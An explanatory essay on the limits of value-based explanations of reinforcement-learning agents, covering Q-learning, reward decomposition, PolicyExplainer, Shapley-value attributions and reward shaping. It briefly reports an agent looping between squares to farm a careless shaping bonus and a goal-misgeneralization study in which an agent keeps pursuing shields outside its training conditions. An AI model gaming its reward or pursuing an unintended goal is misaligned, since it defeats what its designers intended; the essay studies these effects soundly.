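# Limits of Value-Based Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Policies

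## How a reinforcement-learning agent acts, and what a value-based explanation shows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards are numbers that designers assign to events. An agent might receive points in a game, a small penalty for every step a robot takes, or a bonus when a simulated patient improves. These agents play video games, steer robots and recommend drug treatments, and many act well even though nobody can directly see why they act as they do. The field of explainable reinforcement learning studies this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

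Many reinforcement-learning agents learn to estimate how much future reward they will receive. A value-based explanation shows a person that estimate and offers it as the reason for an action. For example, it might say that a robot turned left because it expected the most reward from turning left. This explanation is right for some agents, and telling which ones requires some technical detail about how agents work.

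### A robot on six squares

Picture a robot that starts on square A and has to reach square F, moving one square at a time and never diagonally.

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | A (start) | B | C |
| bottom | D | E (puddle) | F (goal) |

The square the robot stands on is the state, and each move is an action. An ordinary move earns a reward of −1, so long routes earn less than short ones. Moving into the puddle adds a penalty of 3, for a reward of −4. The move into F earns +10 and ends the run. In more complex problems the state is a longer description, such as a set of blood measurements, but the scheme is the same. It is called a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action.

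The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for each step of delay, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. Here γ is 0.9. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. The value of a state, V, is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from that state. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

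Two moves are open to the robot on A. Suppose that it makes the best available moves later on. From C the goal is one step away, so V(C) = 10. From B the robot moves to C, so V(B) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Going right from A therefore has the value

Q(A, right) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

Going down leads through the puddle. From E the goal is again one step away, so V(E) = 10, and V(D) = −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Hence

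Q(A, down) = −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

Right is better by 2.7. The Q-values depend on the discount as well as the map. With γ = 1, they would be 8 and 5. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both would be −1 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either move. The Q-values also depend on what the robot does later. If it wandered after its first step, the Q-values for that step would be lower.

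### How the agent picks a move

A Q-learning agent learns Q-values and lets them decide. Its table of values may start at zero. After each move it shifts one entry part of the way towards a better-informed figure, namely the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s and a are the old state and the action, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry shifts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot's first run goes from A to B, then to C, then into F. The move from B to C has a reward of −1 and leads to a square whose entries are still zero, so its entry falls from 0 to −0.5. The entry for the move from C into F rises from 0 to 5. If the robot takes the same route on its second run, the target for moving from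 B to C is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the entry rises from −0.5 to 1.5. Over repeated runs, the reward at the goal raises the entries for earlier moves too, until the entry for going right from A settles near 6.2. During training the agent occasionally makes a random move, because otherwise it would never learn about moves that look poor at first. The rest of the time it takes the action with the highest Q-value. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values (the best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN), and the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

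Picking the action with the highest value is difficult when the action is something like a steering angle, because there are infinitely many angles to compare. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by using two networks. The actor turns the state directly into an action or into a probability for each action, and the critic estimates values that are used to train the actor. Suppose the critic currently estimates V(A) as 4 and V(B) as 8, and the robot moves right from A to B. The reward plus the discounted value of B is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is 2.2 higher than the critic's estimate for A. Training then makes the actor more likely to move right from A and raises the critic's estimate for A. In the basic design, the actor chooses actions without the critic once training ends.

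A person can check a table for six squares line by line, but cannot check a neural network this way. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the number of parameters. Because nobody can trace each one and then build up an understanding of the whole network, even experts cannot tell which features of a situation the network uses or how. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, had about 159 million parameters and took in some 16,000 numbers per hero at every step. Such a policy is a black box, and people have to explain it from outside or with added tools.

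Designers can avoid the problem by building a policy that people can read, such as a short list of rules. This is called an intrinsic explanation. A post hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the policy unchanged. Saulières notes that some post hoc methods use only the agent's observed behaviour or a simpler model that imitates it. Displaying expected reward is especially appealing as a post hoc explanation because training has usually already produced the number.

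### What people see

The plainest display is a bar for each action, as tall as its Q-value. For the robot on A that means one bar at 6.2 and another at 3.5. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a more informative version for agents that take the action with the highest Q-value. Designers sort the rewards into types that mean something to a person (in a strategy game, damage to enemies and damage to allies), and the agent learns a separate value for each type. This is reward decomposition. The parts add up to the whole, so each action gets a small group of bars instead of one. For the robot on A they would have these heights:

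| Action | Steps | Puddle | Goal | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | −1.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| down | −1.9 | −2.7 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The entire difference between the two moves is now in the puddle column. This form of the method requires the designers to split the reward before the agent starts to learn.

The same information can be given in words. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a program that does this for a robot that picks up objects. The program uses the values shown in the bars to fill in prepared sentences, which explain why the robot chose an action or why it preferred one action to another. To compare two actions, the program subtracts their values for each type of reward.

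A heatmap colours each state by its value. An earlier survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes one that plots the Q-values for each part of a task over a map of the environment. On the six squares, C and E would have the deepest colour, at 10, followed by B at 8, A at 6.2 and D at 5. The puddle ties for the highest value. This is correct because V counts only future rewards, and a robot standing in the puddle has already received the penalty for getting wet. But a reader who takes deep colour to mean "good place to go" will misread the map.

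In a game, the display may be a single percentage. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and there is no discount, the expected return is the chance of winning. OpenAI attached a small network to OpenAI Five that read the agent's internal memory and predicted the result, and trained it much like a value estimate. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in the first game of the 2019 final, the predicted chance of winning was 95% about 18 minutes in, after OpenAI Five had killed three human-controlled heroes in a row. A companion display showed predictions of whether each hero would soon help to destroy a given building. OpenAI trained these predictions with a discount, so the curves are not plain probabilities, although they look like them. A low value could mean that the hero was unlikely to help destroy the building, or that it would do so later.

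Each of these displays covers a single moment. To show how an agent behaves overall, researchers make a policy summary, often a handful of video clips. Many methods choose the clips by value, favouring moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two approaches, showing clips of a driving agent or a Pacman player alongside bars that split the expected reward for each available action into its components.

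### PolicyExplainer

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, presented PolicyExplainer, an interface that combines several of these displays for people who know nothing of reinforcement learning. One panel lists states, starting with those in which the best action's Q-value most exceeds the average, and marks each with a box that runs from light orange to dark red as the state's value rises. Another panel gives every state a row of coloured swatches, one per action. The colour encodes the Q-value, a border marks the action the policy takes, and pointing at a swatch shows the action's expected reward. A trajectory view shows what the agent would do from a chosen state onwards.

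The user can also click to ask "Why?", "Why not?" or "When?", and the tool answers these questions without using values. Mishra and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a branching series of threshold tests on features of the state, to predict the action the policy picks in each state. They deliberately let the tree overfit, since they had the full list of states and it didn't need to handle unseen ones, and it matched the policy at least 99% of the time. A "Why?" answer lists the tests that lead to the chosen action. For "Why not?", the tool finds the most similar state in which the policy would take the other action and shows the two lists of tests side by side.

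Their first worked case is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for delivering the passenger. An imagined user, Gary, picks a state in which both the passenger and the destination are south of the taxi. The policy moves the taxi south. The swatches show only slightly lower values for north and east, which puzzles Gary until he realizes that the only penalty for a wrong turn is the extra steps needed to correct it. He is right, but the swatches showed only that the values were close, and he explained why from his own knowledge of the grid.

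### From the display to a conclusion

Somebody who sees "right 6.2, down 3.5" beside a moving robot will tend to conclude that it went right because it expected the most reward there, that the expectation is sound, and perhaps that this is how the robot behaves in general. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The number shown is what selected the action.
2. The number forecasts the future correctly.
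3. The number contains the reason for the action, and not only the strength of the preference.
4. Examples chosen by value represent the policy.
5. The reader draws the right conclusion from the display.

Premise 2 bears on whether to rely on the agent. Premises 1 and 3 bear on why it acted, and therefore on whether the explanation is faithful, meaning true to what produced the behaviour. These two questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers, even on the six-square grid. Suppose someone moves the puddle from E to C after a Q-learning robot has finished training. Its table still reads 6.2 for right and 3.5 for down, so it goes right, through the puddle, and collects 3.5. The 6.2 was a badly wrong forecast, but it was what made the robot go right. Now suppose an actor-critic robot is on the original grid, with a critic that predicts its return perfectly. The robot would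 make the same moves with the critic switched off, so the critic's forecast did not select them.

The same number can even determine choices in one stage of a match but not in the next. OpenAI did not train its Dota agent to draft (choose its team's heroes before play begins). A separate program drafted by computing the predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups and choosing, at each turn, the hero with the best worst-case prospects. After the human team's first pick in the final, the predicted chance rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. In the draft, "it took this hero because that gave the best chance of winning" was literally true. Once play began, the agent did not use this prediction to choose its actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the outputs "not necessary for gameplay or training".

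All three agents in PolicyExplainer take the action with the highest Q-value, so premise 1 is safe there, but premise 3 is not. In the second worked case, a robot that can carry two boxes carries only one at a time. It receives −1 per step, +20 for picking up a box, +350 for a successful drop-off and +500 for finishing. The user, Gary, looks at the point where the robot passes over the second box while holding the first, and finds a minor dip in the Q-value for picking it up. Several explanations could account for the dip. The reward may be given once per drop-off regardless of the number of boxes, so that two trips bring more reward; heavy discounting may favour delivering the first box immediately; or the learned estimate may be wrong. Gary asks "Why not?" and gets the conditions under which the robot moves east, one of which is that it already holds a box, alongside the conditions under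 which it picks a box up. He then asks "When?" about picking up, and learns that the robot does so only when its hands are empty. This satisfies Gary, although the answers don't explain why the robot's Q-values favour carrying one box at a time over carrying two.

The other premises matter for the third agent, a DQN that recommends drugs for simulated HIV patients. Its states vary continuously, so Mishra and colleagues kept only the 568 that ranked highest on a measure of importance. The panels describe those 568 states, and a physician must rely on premise 4 to apply them to a patient who resembles none of them. Three HIV researchers tried the tool, and one suggested that it show confidence values instead of Q-values. That suggestion concerns premise 2, because a doctor cannot judge from a high expected reward how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

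As for premise 5, ten computer-science students with little or no background in reinforcement learning studied the tool's answers about the taxi and reported when they thought they had understood. All ten then gave 6 or 7 out of 7 to the statement that the explanations had increased their trust in the agent. The study recorded their times and ratings but did not test whether their understanding was correct.

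## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to an agent's decision

The students who tried PolicyExplainer could report that its answers had convinced them, but that would not show that the answers were true of the taxi agent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. They were writing about language software, but the definition also applies to agents.

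Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs.

### Accuracy, plausibility and usefulness

A forecast can be wrong and still cause an action. The robot went right, through the puddle that had moved after training, because its table listed 6.2 for right and 3.5 for down. Suppose an engineer leaves the table alone but corrects the display to show what the robot would really collect after each move. The bars now read 3.5 for right and 6.2 for down. They are accurate, but unlike the old bars, they don't explain why the robot picked the worse move.

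Plausibility is easier to mistake for faithfulness. "It went right to keep out of the puddle" sounds correct for any robot that goes right from A on the original grid, but it would be false of a robot that had learned to go right from that corner wherever the puddle was. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same distinction to agents that play Crafter, an open-world game: a good explanation should reveal the particular policy's preferences, not general knowledge of how to play. Software that learns from explanations written by people is especially prone to giving plausible but unfaithful explanations, because it learns to produce what a person would write. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They also advise against asking people to rate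 faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether the explanation was right would not need it.

An explanation can help people even when it is untrue. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical cases, a program highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program arrived at its answers.

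There is some disagreement about what counts as the "reasoning process". Suppose two robots make the same move on every square, one by looking up Q-values and the other by using an actor without its critic. "It went right because right had the highest Q-value" is true only of the first robot. But Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models which make the same decisions reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explained the two robots differently would count as unfaithful. That verdict is wrong if the question is what caused the move. A test that uses only inputs and actions cannot determine whether a robot used a value estimate to choose its move.

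### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

An explanation may also be correct about something other than what the reader wanted to know. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things one might explain about an agent. Behaviour is the action the agent takes, or the probability of its taking that action. The outcome is what follows from its behaviour, usually the return it actually collects. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

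Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance to the destination. At the first junction the arrow points right, the distance is 10 miles, and the car turns right. The arrow explains the turn, but because both roads are equally long, it makes no difference to the length of the trip. The distance helps a passenger predict when they will arrive, even if the car ignores it.

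A value estimate is a prediction, so explaining it means explaining why the prediction is high or low. This is different from explaining why the agent chose an action, such as turning a car right.

### Dividing the credit among features

Many explanations name the features of a state that mattered, such as the arrow, the distance or a coordinate on a grid. A popular measure of how much each feature mattered is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together. Suppose a parliament has three parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can win together and none can win alone, so the party with 2 seats has the same Shapley value as the other two, one third.

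To apply this to an agent, researchers treat the features as players. They choose a quantity v to explain and work out what it would be if only some of the features were visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ].

F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the whole sum equal to the average difference i makes over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. With two features, i and j, there are only two orders:

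φᵢ = ½ [v(i) − v(none)] + ½ [v(i and j) − v(j)].

Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise picks a direction at random. The probability v that it turns right at the first junction is 1 when the arrow is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The arrow's share is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance's share is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. A second car turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles. For this car, v is 1 unless both clues are hidden, and each clue's share is 0.25.

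The second car also shows why researchers have trouble agreeing on a test for faithfulness. The car is certain to turn right when it sees only the arrow, so the arrow is sufficient for the turn, but it is also certain to turn right when only the arrow is hidden, so the turn doesn't depend on the arrow. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to be "accurate about the model" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which depends on what people will use it for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making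 directly and have to rely on proxies.

Shapley values are attractive because they are the only way to share credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the full change in v between seeing nothing and seeing everything. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares. A feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If v is a weighted sum of two quantities, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares for those quantities. These conditions guarantee a fair division of whatever v measures, but the researcher still has to choose v.

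### When v is the value estimate

Several groups of researchers have made v the agent's value estimate, including for agents that control traffic lights and respond to emergencies on power grids. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined what the resulting numbers mean. Their simplest case is a grid two squares wide and three high. Every move costs 1, reaching the top row earns an extra 10, and there is no discount. The best move is north from every square. The table shows the Q-value of going north:

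| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | goal | goal |
| y = 2 | state 3: 9 | state 4: 9 |
| y = 1 | state 1: 8 | state 2: 8 |

Suppose the robot is in state 1. If both coordinates are hidden, it could equally well be in any of the four states, so the best estimate is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, which is 8.5. If only y is visible, it must be in the bottom row and the estimate is 8. If only x is visible, it is in state 1 or state 3, and the estimate is 8.5. With both visible the estimate is 8. The shares are therefore

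φ(y) = ½ (8 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8.5) = −0.5

φ(x) = ½ (8.5 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8) = 0.

The robot goes north and collects 8 from state 1 whatever it sees. Somebody who reads −0.5 as a reason for the robot's behaviour will wrongly think that y counted against going north, or that seeing y reduced what the robot collected.

The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake. A loss is worth −1 and a draw 0, and the agent also plays perfectly, so every game is a draw. In the position Beechey and colleagues chose, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. The squares holding those two marks are the reason for its move. But the value estimate is 0 in every position, so it is still 0 when squares are hidden, and all nine squares get a share of 0.

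Both errors have the same source. An agent that couldn't see a feature might act differently and so collect a different return, but the calculation leaves this out. It averages estimates from different states, and each estimate assumes that the agent sees everything and follows its usual policy. For example, an X player that couldn't see the opponent's marks would sometimes lose because it failed to block, but the average doesn't include those losses.

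### Letting the policy change

To measure how features affect the outcome, Beechey and colleagues hide them from the policy. In the state under study, the agent follows the average of its policy over all states that match the features it can still see. In every other state, it acts normally. The quantity v is now the return this agent would collect. On the two-by-three grid, the average action is always north, so both coordinates get 0. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent's two squares get the largest shares.

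In another of their grids, seeing a feature can lower the robot's expected return. The robot has to go east from one corner, where an obstacle blocks the way north, and north from everywhere else. It spends a seventh of its time in the corner. In the square next to the corner, going north is correct and is worth 7. With both coordinates hidden, the robot goes north from there with probability 6/7 and otherwise wastes a move by bumping into the edge, so its expected return is 6.83. If it sees only that it is in the bottom row (y), it is more likely to be in the corner as far as it can tell, so it goes east a third of the time and its expected return drops to 6.5. The share for y is ½(6.5 − 6.83) + ½(7 − 7), or about −0.17. The share for x is about +0.33, because knowing x rules out the corner.

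A feature can also drive a choice without affecting performance. In the 2023 paper, a car reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and its policy is to turn left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign deserves credit for the turn, but it would be wrong to conclude that the car needs the sign to do well. The 2025 paper puts numbers on the version with arrows and distances. The car meets two junctions. At the first, both roads lead to a return of 8. At the second, the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles; turning left earns 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and earns −1. These are the arrow's shares:

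| Junction | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (return collected) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first: right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| second: left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the same arrow helps cause the turn and has no effect on the return. It lowers the forecast because a right arrow shows that the car is still at the first junction, where the return is 8 instead of 9.

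### Do value attributions really say nothing about behaviour?

In 2023 Beechey and colleagues concluded that Shapley values of a value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". The grid and tic-tac-toe examples prove only that no relation is guaranteed, and the 2025 paper contains an example where the relation is perfect. An agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either or both. After each decision the game ends with probability one half, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the dice then add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. Beechey and colleagues calculated each die's share of the value estimate and found that it was negative exactly when the agent re-rolled that die. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the shares are −0.22 and +0.23, and the agent re-rolls the 3.

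This works because a low die lowers the forecast and the agent can change the die. On the grid, a low y also lowers the forecast, but it does not affect which way to go. Somebody who sees only the shares cannot tell these two situations apart.

The 2023 conclusion is also too strong for agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value. Their estimates do decide what they do, so the features behind the estimates must matter to the choice. The calculation on the grid misses this because it considers the value of north alone, while the choice depends on how north compares with the other moves. The rules of the grid give the rest of the Q-values (a robot that bumps into the edge loses 1 and stays where it is):

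| | north | east | west | south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| states 1 and 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| states 3 and 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The value of north exceeds the value of east by 1 in every state. If v is this gap instead of the value of north, both coordinates correctly get a share of 0. The same is true for north and west. For north and south, the gap is 1 in the bottom row and 2 in the row above, and y again gets −0.5 in state 1. This correctly indicates that the gap is smaller than usual there, but north still has the higher value, and hiding y would not change the move. A feature's share of the gap measures its effect on the strength of a preference, and even a large effect may not change the choice.

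Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*. They apply Shapley values to the gap between the best action and an alternative, or to the average gap over all actions, and limit the method to fully trained agents that reliably take the highest-valued action. It would also help in tic-tac-toe, where the value of the position is 0 everywhere, but the Q-value is 0 for the blocking move and −1 for any other move, so there is a gap to explain.

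The shares of a single value estimate explain the forecast. On the grid, the −0.5 correctly shows that the forecast in state 1 is half a point below average because the robot is in the bottom row, further from the goal. An engineer could use such figures to check whether a value estimate depends on irrelevant measurements. The shares of a single estimate are not evidence of what drove an action or of what the agent needs to perform well. Comparing shares across actions does give evidence about behaviour, provided that the agent chooses by those values.

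The same information can contribute positively to an agent's choice but negatively to its prediction, as Beechey and colleagues show with a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent has guessed AA and learned that one letter is correct and in the right place, and it now guesses BA. This clue makes a large positive contribution to both the behaviour and the outcome, since it narrows the possible codes to two. Its contribution to the prediction is large and negative, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

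### What it means to hide a feature

Shapley values of the policy itself are about behaviour, but they can still be unfaithful to its cause because of how the calculation hides a feature. Beechey and colleagues hide a feature by averaging over the states that the agent actually visits. The car meets only two signs, a right arrow with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles, so anyone who sees the distance can work out the arrow. The two features therefore get equal shares of 0.25. The shares would be the same for a car that reads only the arrow, so the distance would get half the credit for a decision in which it played no part.

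The alternative is to fill in the hidden feature at random, without regard to the visible ones. The distance then gets 0 for a car that reads only the arrow. But this method also uses the car's response to a sign with a left arrow and 10 miles, a combination it never meets, and a neural network's response to such an input may mean little. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own method for this reason, and add that neural networks usually make at least some use of every feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) presents the choice of method as the one in its title and argues that it depends on the application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting features with no direct effect may be useful to someone looking for proxies, such as a variable that a lender's model uses in place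 of a forbidden one. But giving credit to an unread distance is a mistake when the question is what caused a particular action.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that, for some classifiers, even exact Shapley values assign zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. Beechey and colleagues warn that their Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. They also corrected their 2023 interpretation of one result, about a taxi's coordinates. They had swapped the x and y contributions, and had reasoned from a few groups of features although the Shapley value is an average over all groups.

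### What the calculation costs

An exact explanation requires an average over the states for every possible group of features, so the computation grows with the number of states multiplied by 2 to the power of the number of features. A four-by-four game of Minesweeper has 16 features, and so 65,536 groups, and about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe a game of this size as the limit of what is feasible. Explaining outcomes takes more computation than explaining behaviour or predictions, because the agent's expected return with some features hidden must be computed for each group.

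*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact Shapley sums with neural networks. One network learns what the agent would do, on average, with some features hidden. Another learns to output the Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes a single pass through the trained network. Explaining outcomes requires another network to estimate returns. On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact values for comparison, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. However, errors in one network carried over into the next.

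They then explained behaviour in much larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion states, so an exact explanation would involve about 2 × 10²² terms. Training took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, with no clear increase as the game grew. In the small game, a variant without the first network halved the total training time. If the agent is still learning, its explanations can go out of date. When the explaining networks were updated only once or twice per agent update, their errors jumped as the agent improved, while ten or more updates kept the errors fairly low.

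In the large games, nobody can check the explanations against exact values. The second network's training error measures how closely that network reproduces the first network's approximations, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing resources they used, and they leave it to future user studies to test whether the explanations help people.

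## Whether the displayed value is what selected the action

Premise 1, that the number shown is what selected the action, holds for Q-learning agents as long as the display shows the values they actually use. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Q-learning does not represent a policy explicitly, only the values. But much of what the display shows has no effect on the choice.

### Only the comparison counts

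The robot on A has a Q-value of 6.2 for right and 3.5 for down. Suppose an engineer adds the same amount c to both Q-values after training.

| c | Q(A, right) | Q(A, down) | Gap | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | right |
| +100 | 106.2 | 103.5 | 2.7 | right |
| −10 | −3.8 | −6.5 | 2.7 | right |

The engineer could choose a different amount c(s) for every square without changing any of the robot's moves, because the robot only compares actions in the same state. The explanation "It went right because right had the highest value" is therefore true in all three rows. But the robot would also have gone right with a value of −3.8, so it is misleading, even in the top row, to say that it went right because it expected to collect 6.2.

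For a robot that always takes the highest-valued action, the size of the gap between the values doesn't matter either. It would go right even if the values were 6.2 and 6.1. Other agents choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap. Under the common softmax rule, an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its Q-value, so a robot on A would go right 94% of the time. If the engineer halved both values, this would fall to 79%, but adding 100 to both would still change nothing. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, observes that almost all the policies used in reinforcement learning depend only on the differences between a state's Q-values.

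Mixing up these two ways of choosing can make a display wrong. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents a tool that draws a tree of an agent's likely futures by repeatedly sampling actions from its policy and simulating the results. If the agent has only Q-values, the tool converts them to probabilities with the softmax rule. For the robot on A, about 6% of the samples would go down, although a robot that takes the highest-valued action never would. If the designers had multiplied every reward by ten, the gap in Q-values would be 27 and the downward branch would almost disappear, but the robot would behave as before.

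### Different rewards, same behaviour

Designers often change an agent's values in a similar way on purpose, by adding extra rewards to help it learn faster. This is called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. If the robot received an extra reward of 5 each time it entered B, it could collect 16.3 by moving between A and B forever, but only 11.2 by going to the goal.

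Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves, so going in circles brings no profit. On the route from A through B and C to F, the discounted extra rewards add up to

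[0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + 0.9[0.9Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + 0.81[0.9Φ(F) − Φ(C)] = 0.729Φ(F) − Φ(A).

The potentials of the squares in between cancel, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same result for runs of any length. If the designer sets the goal's potential to zero, only −Φ(A) remains, whichever route the robot takes. Every optimal Q-value therefore falls by the potential of its state, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states, so the best action in each state stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this in every environment.

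An extreme choice of potential shows how much the value-based account can change. In this example, each square's potential equals its original value: 6.2 for A, 8 for B, 10 for C, 5 for D and 10 for E.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 |
| C to F (goal) | +10 | 0 |
| A to D | −1 | −2.7 |
| D to E (puddle) | −4 | 0 |
| E to F (goal) | +10 | 0 |

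The Q-values at A are now 0 for right and −2.7 for down, and the best move from every square is the same as before. But a heatmap of the values would be blank, since every square is worth 0. The robot also avoids the lower route for a different reason. With the original rewards, it avoids going down because it would later get wet. With the shaped rewards, it avoids an immediate penalty for entering D, and stepping from D into the puddle carries no penalty.

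Wiewiora compared a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry in its table. He proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), and the agents have the same probability of choosing each action at every step.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if a potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent must correct for it when choosing an action. For example, if going right from A has a potential of 4 and going down has none, the learned values are 2.2 for right and 3.5 for down. The robot adds the 4 back and goes right, but someone who saw only the learned values would expect it to go down.

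*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which changes to the rewards leave optimal behaviour the same. The result implies that, for any numbers written on the robot's five non-goal squares, some set of rewards would make those numbers the correct values without changing the best moves. The reward for each best move has to equal the number on its square minus 0.9 times the number on the next square, and the reward for any other move has to be lower than the same calculation would give. For instance, with 0 on A and 50 on B, moving right from A would have a reward of −45 and could still be the best move.

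Nobody can recover an agent's values just by watching it act optimally. An agent that chooses by the softmax rule reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions reflect the gaps between their values, but Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping remains undetectable. They suggest that observing behaviour in several environments would narrow the possibilities. Such observations still can't rule out potential-based shaping, because shaping preserves the optimal behaviour in every environment. These results count against claims about expected reward inferred from behaviour alone, but not against a display of a Q-learning agent's own table.

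A new situation can sometimes distinguish between two explanations that fit an agent's behaviour equally well during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Monsters were present for nearly all of each 25-step training run, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "shields are useful against monsters" and "shields are always worth having". In 200-step runs, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long runs. Shah and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the agent does not represent that goal internally.

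### Actors and critics that disagree

In actor-critic methods, the actor selects the action and the critic estimates the value, so the displayed value is usually not what selected the action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument". Even when the actor and critic share their early layers, the action and the value are different outputs.

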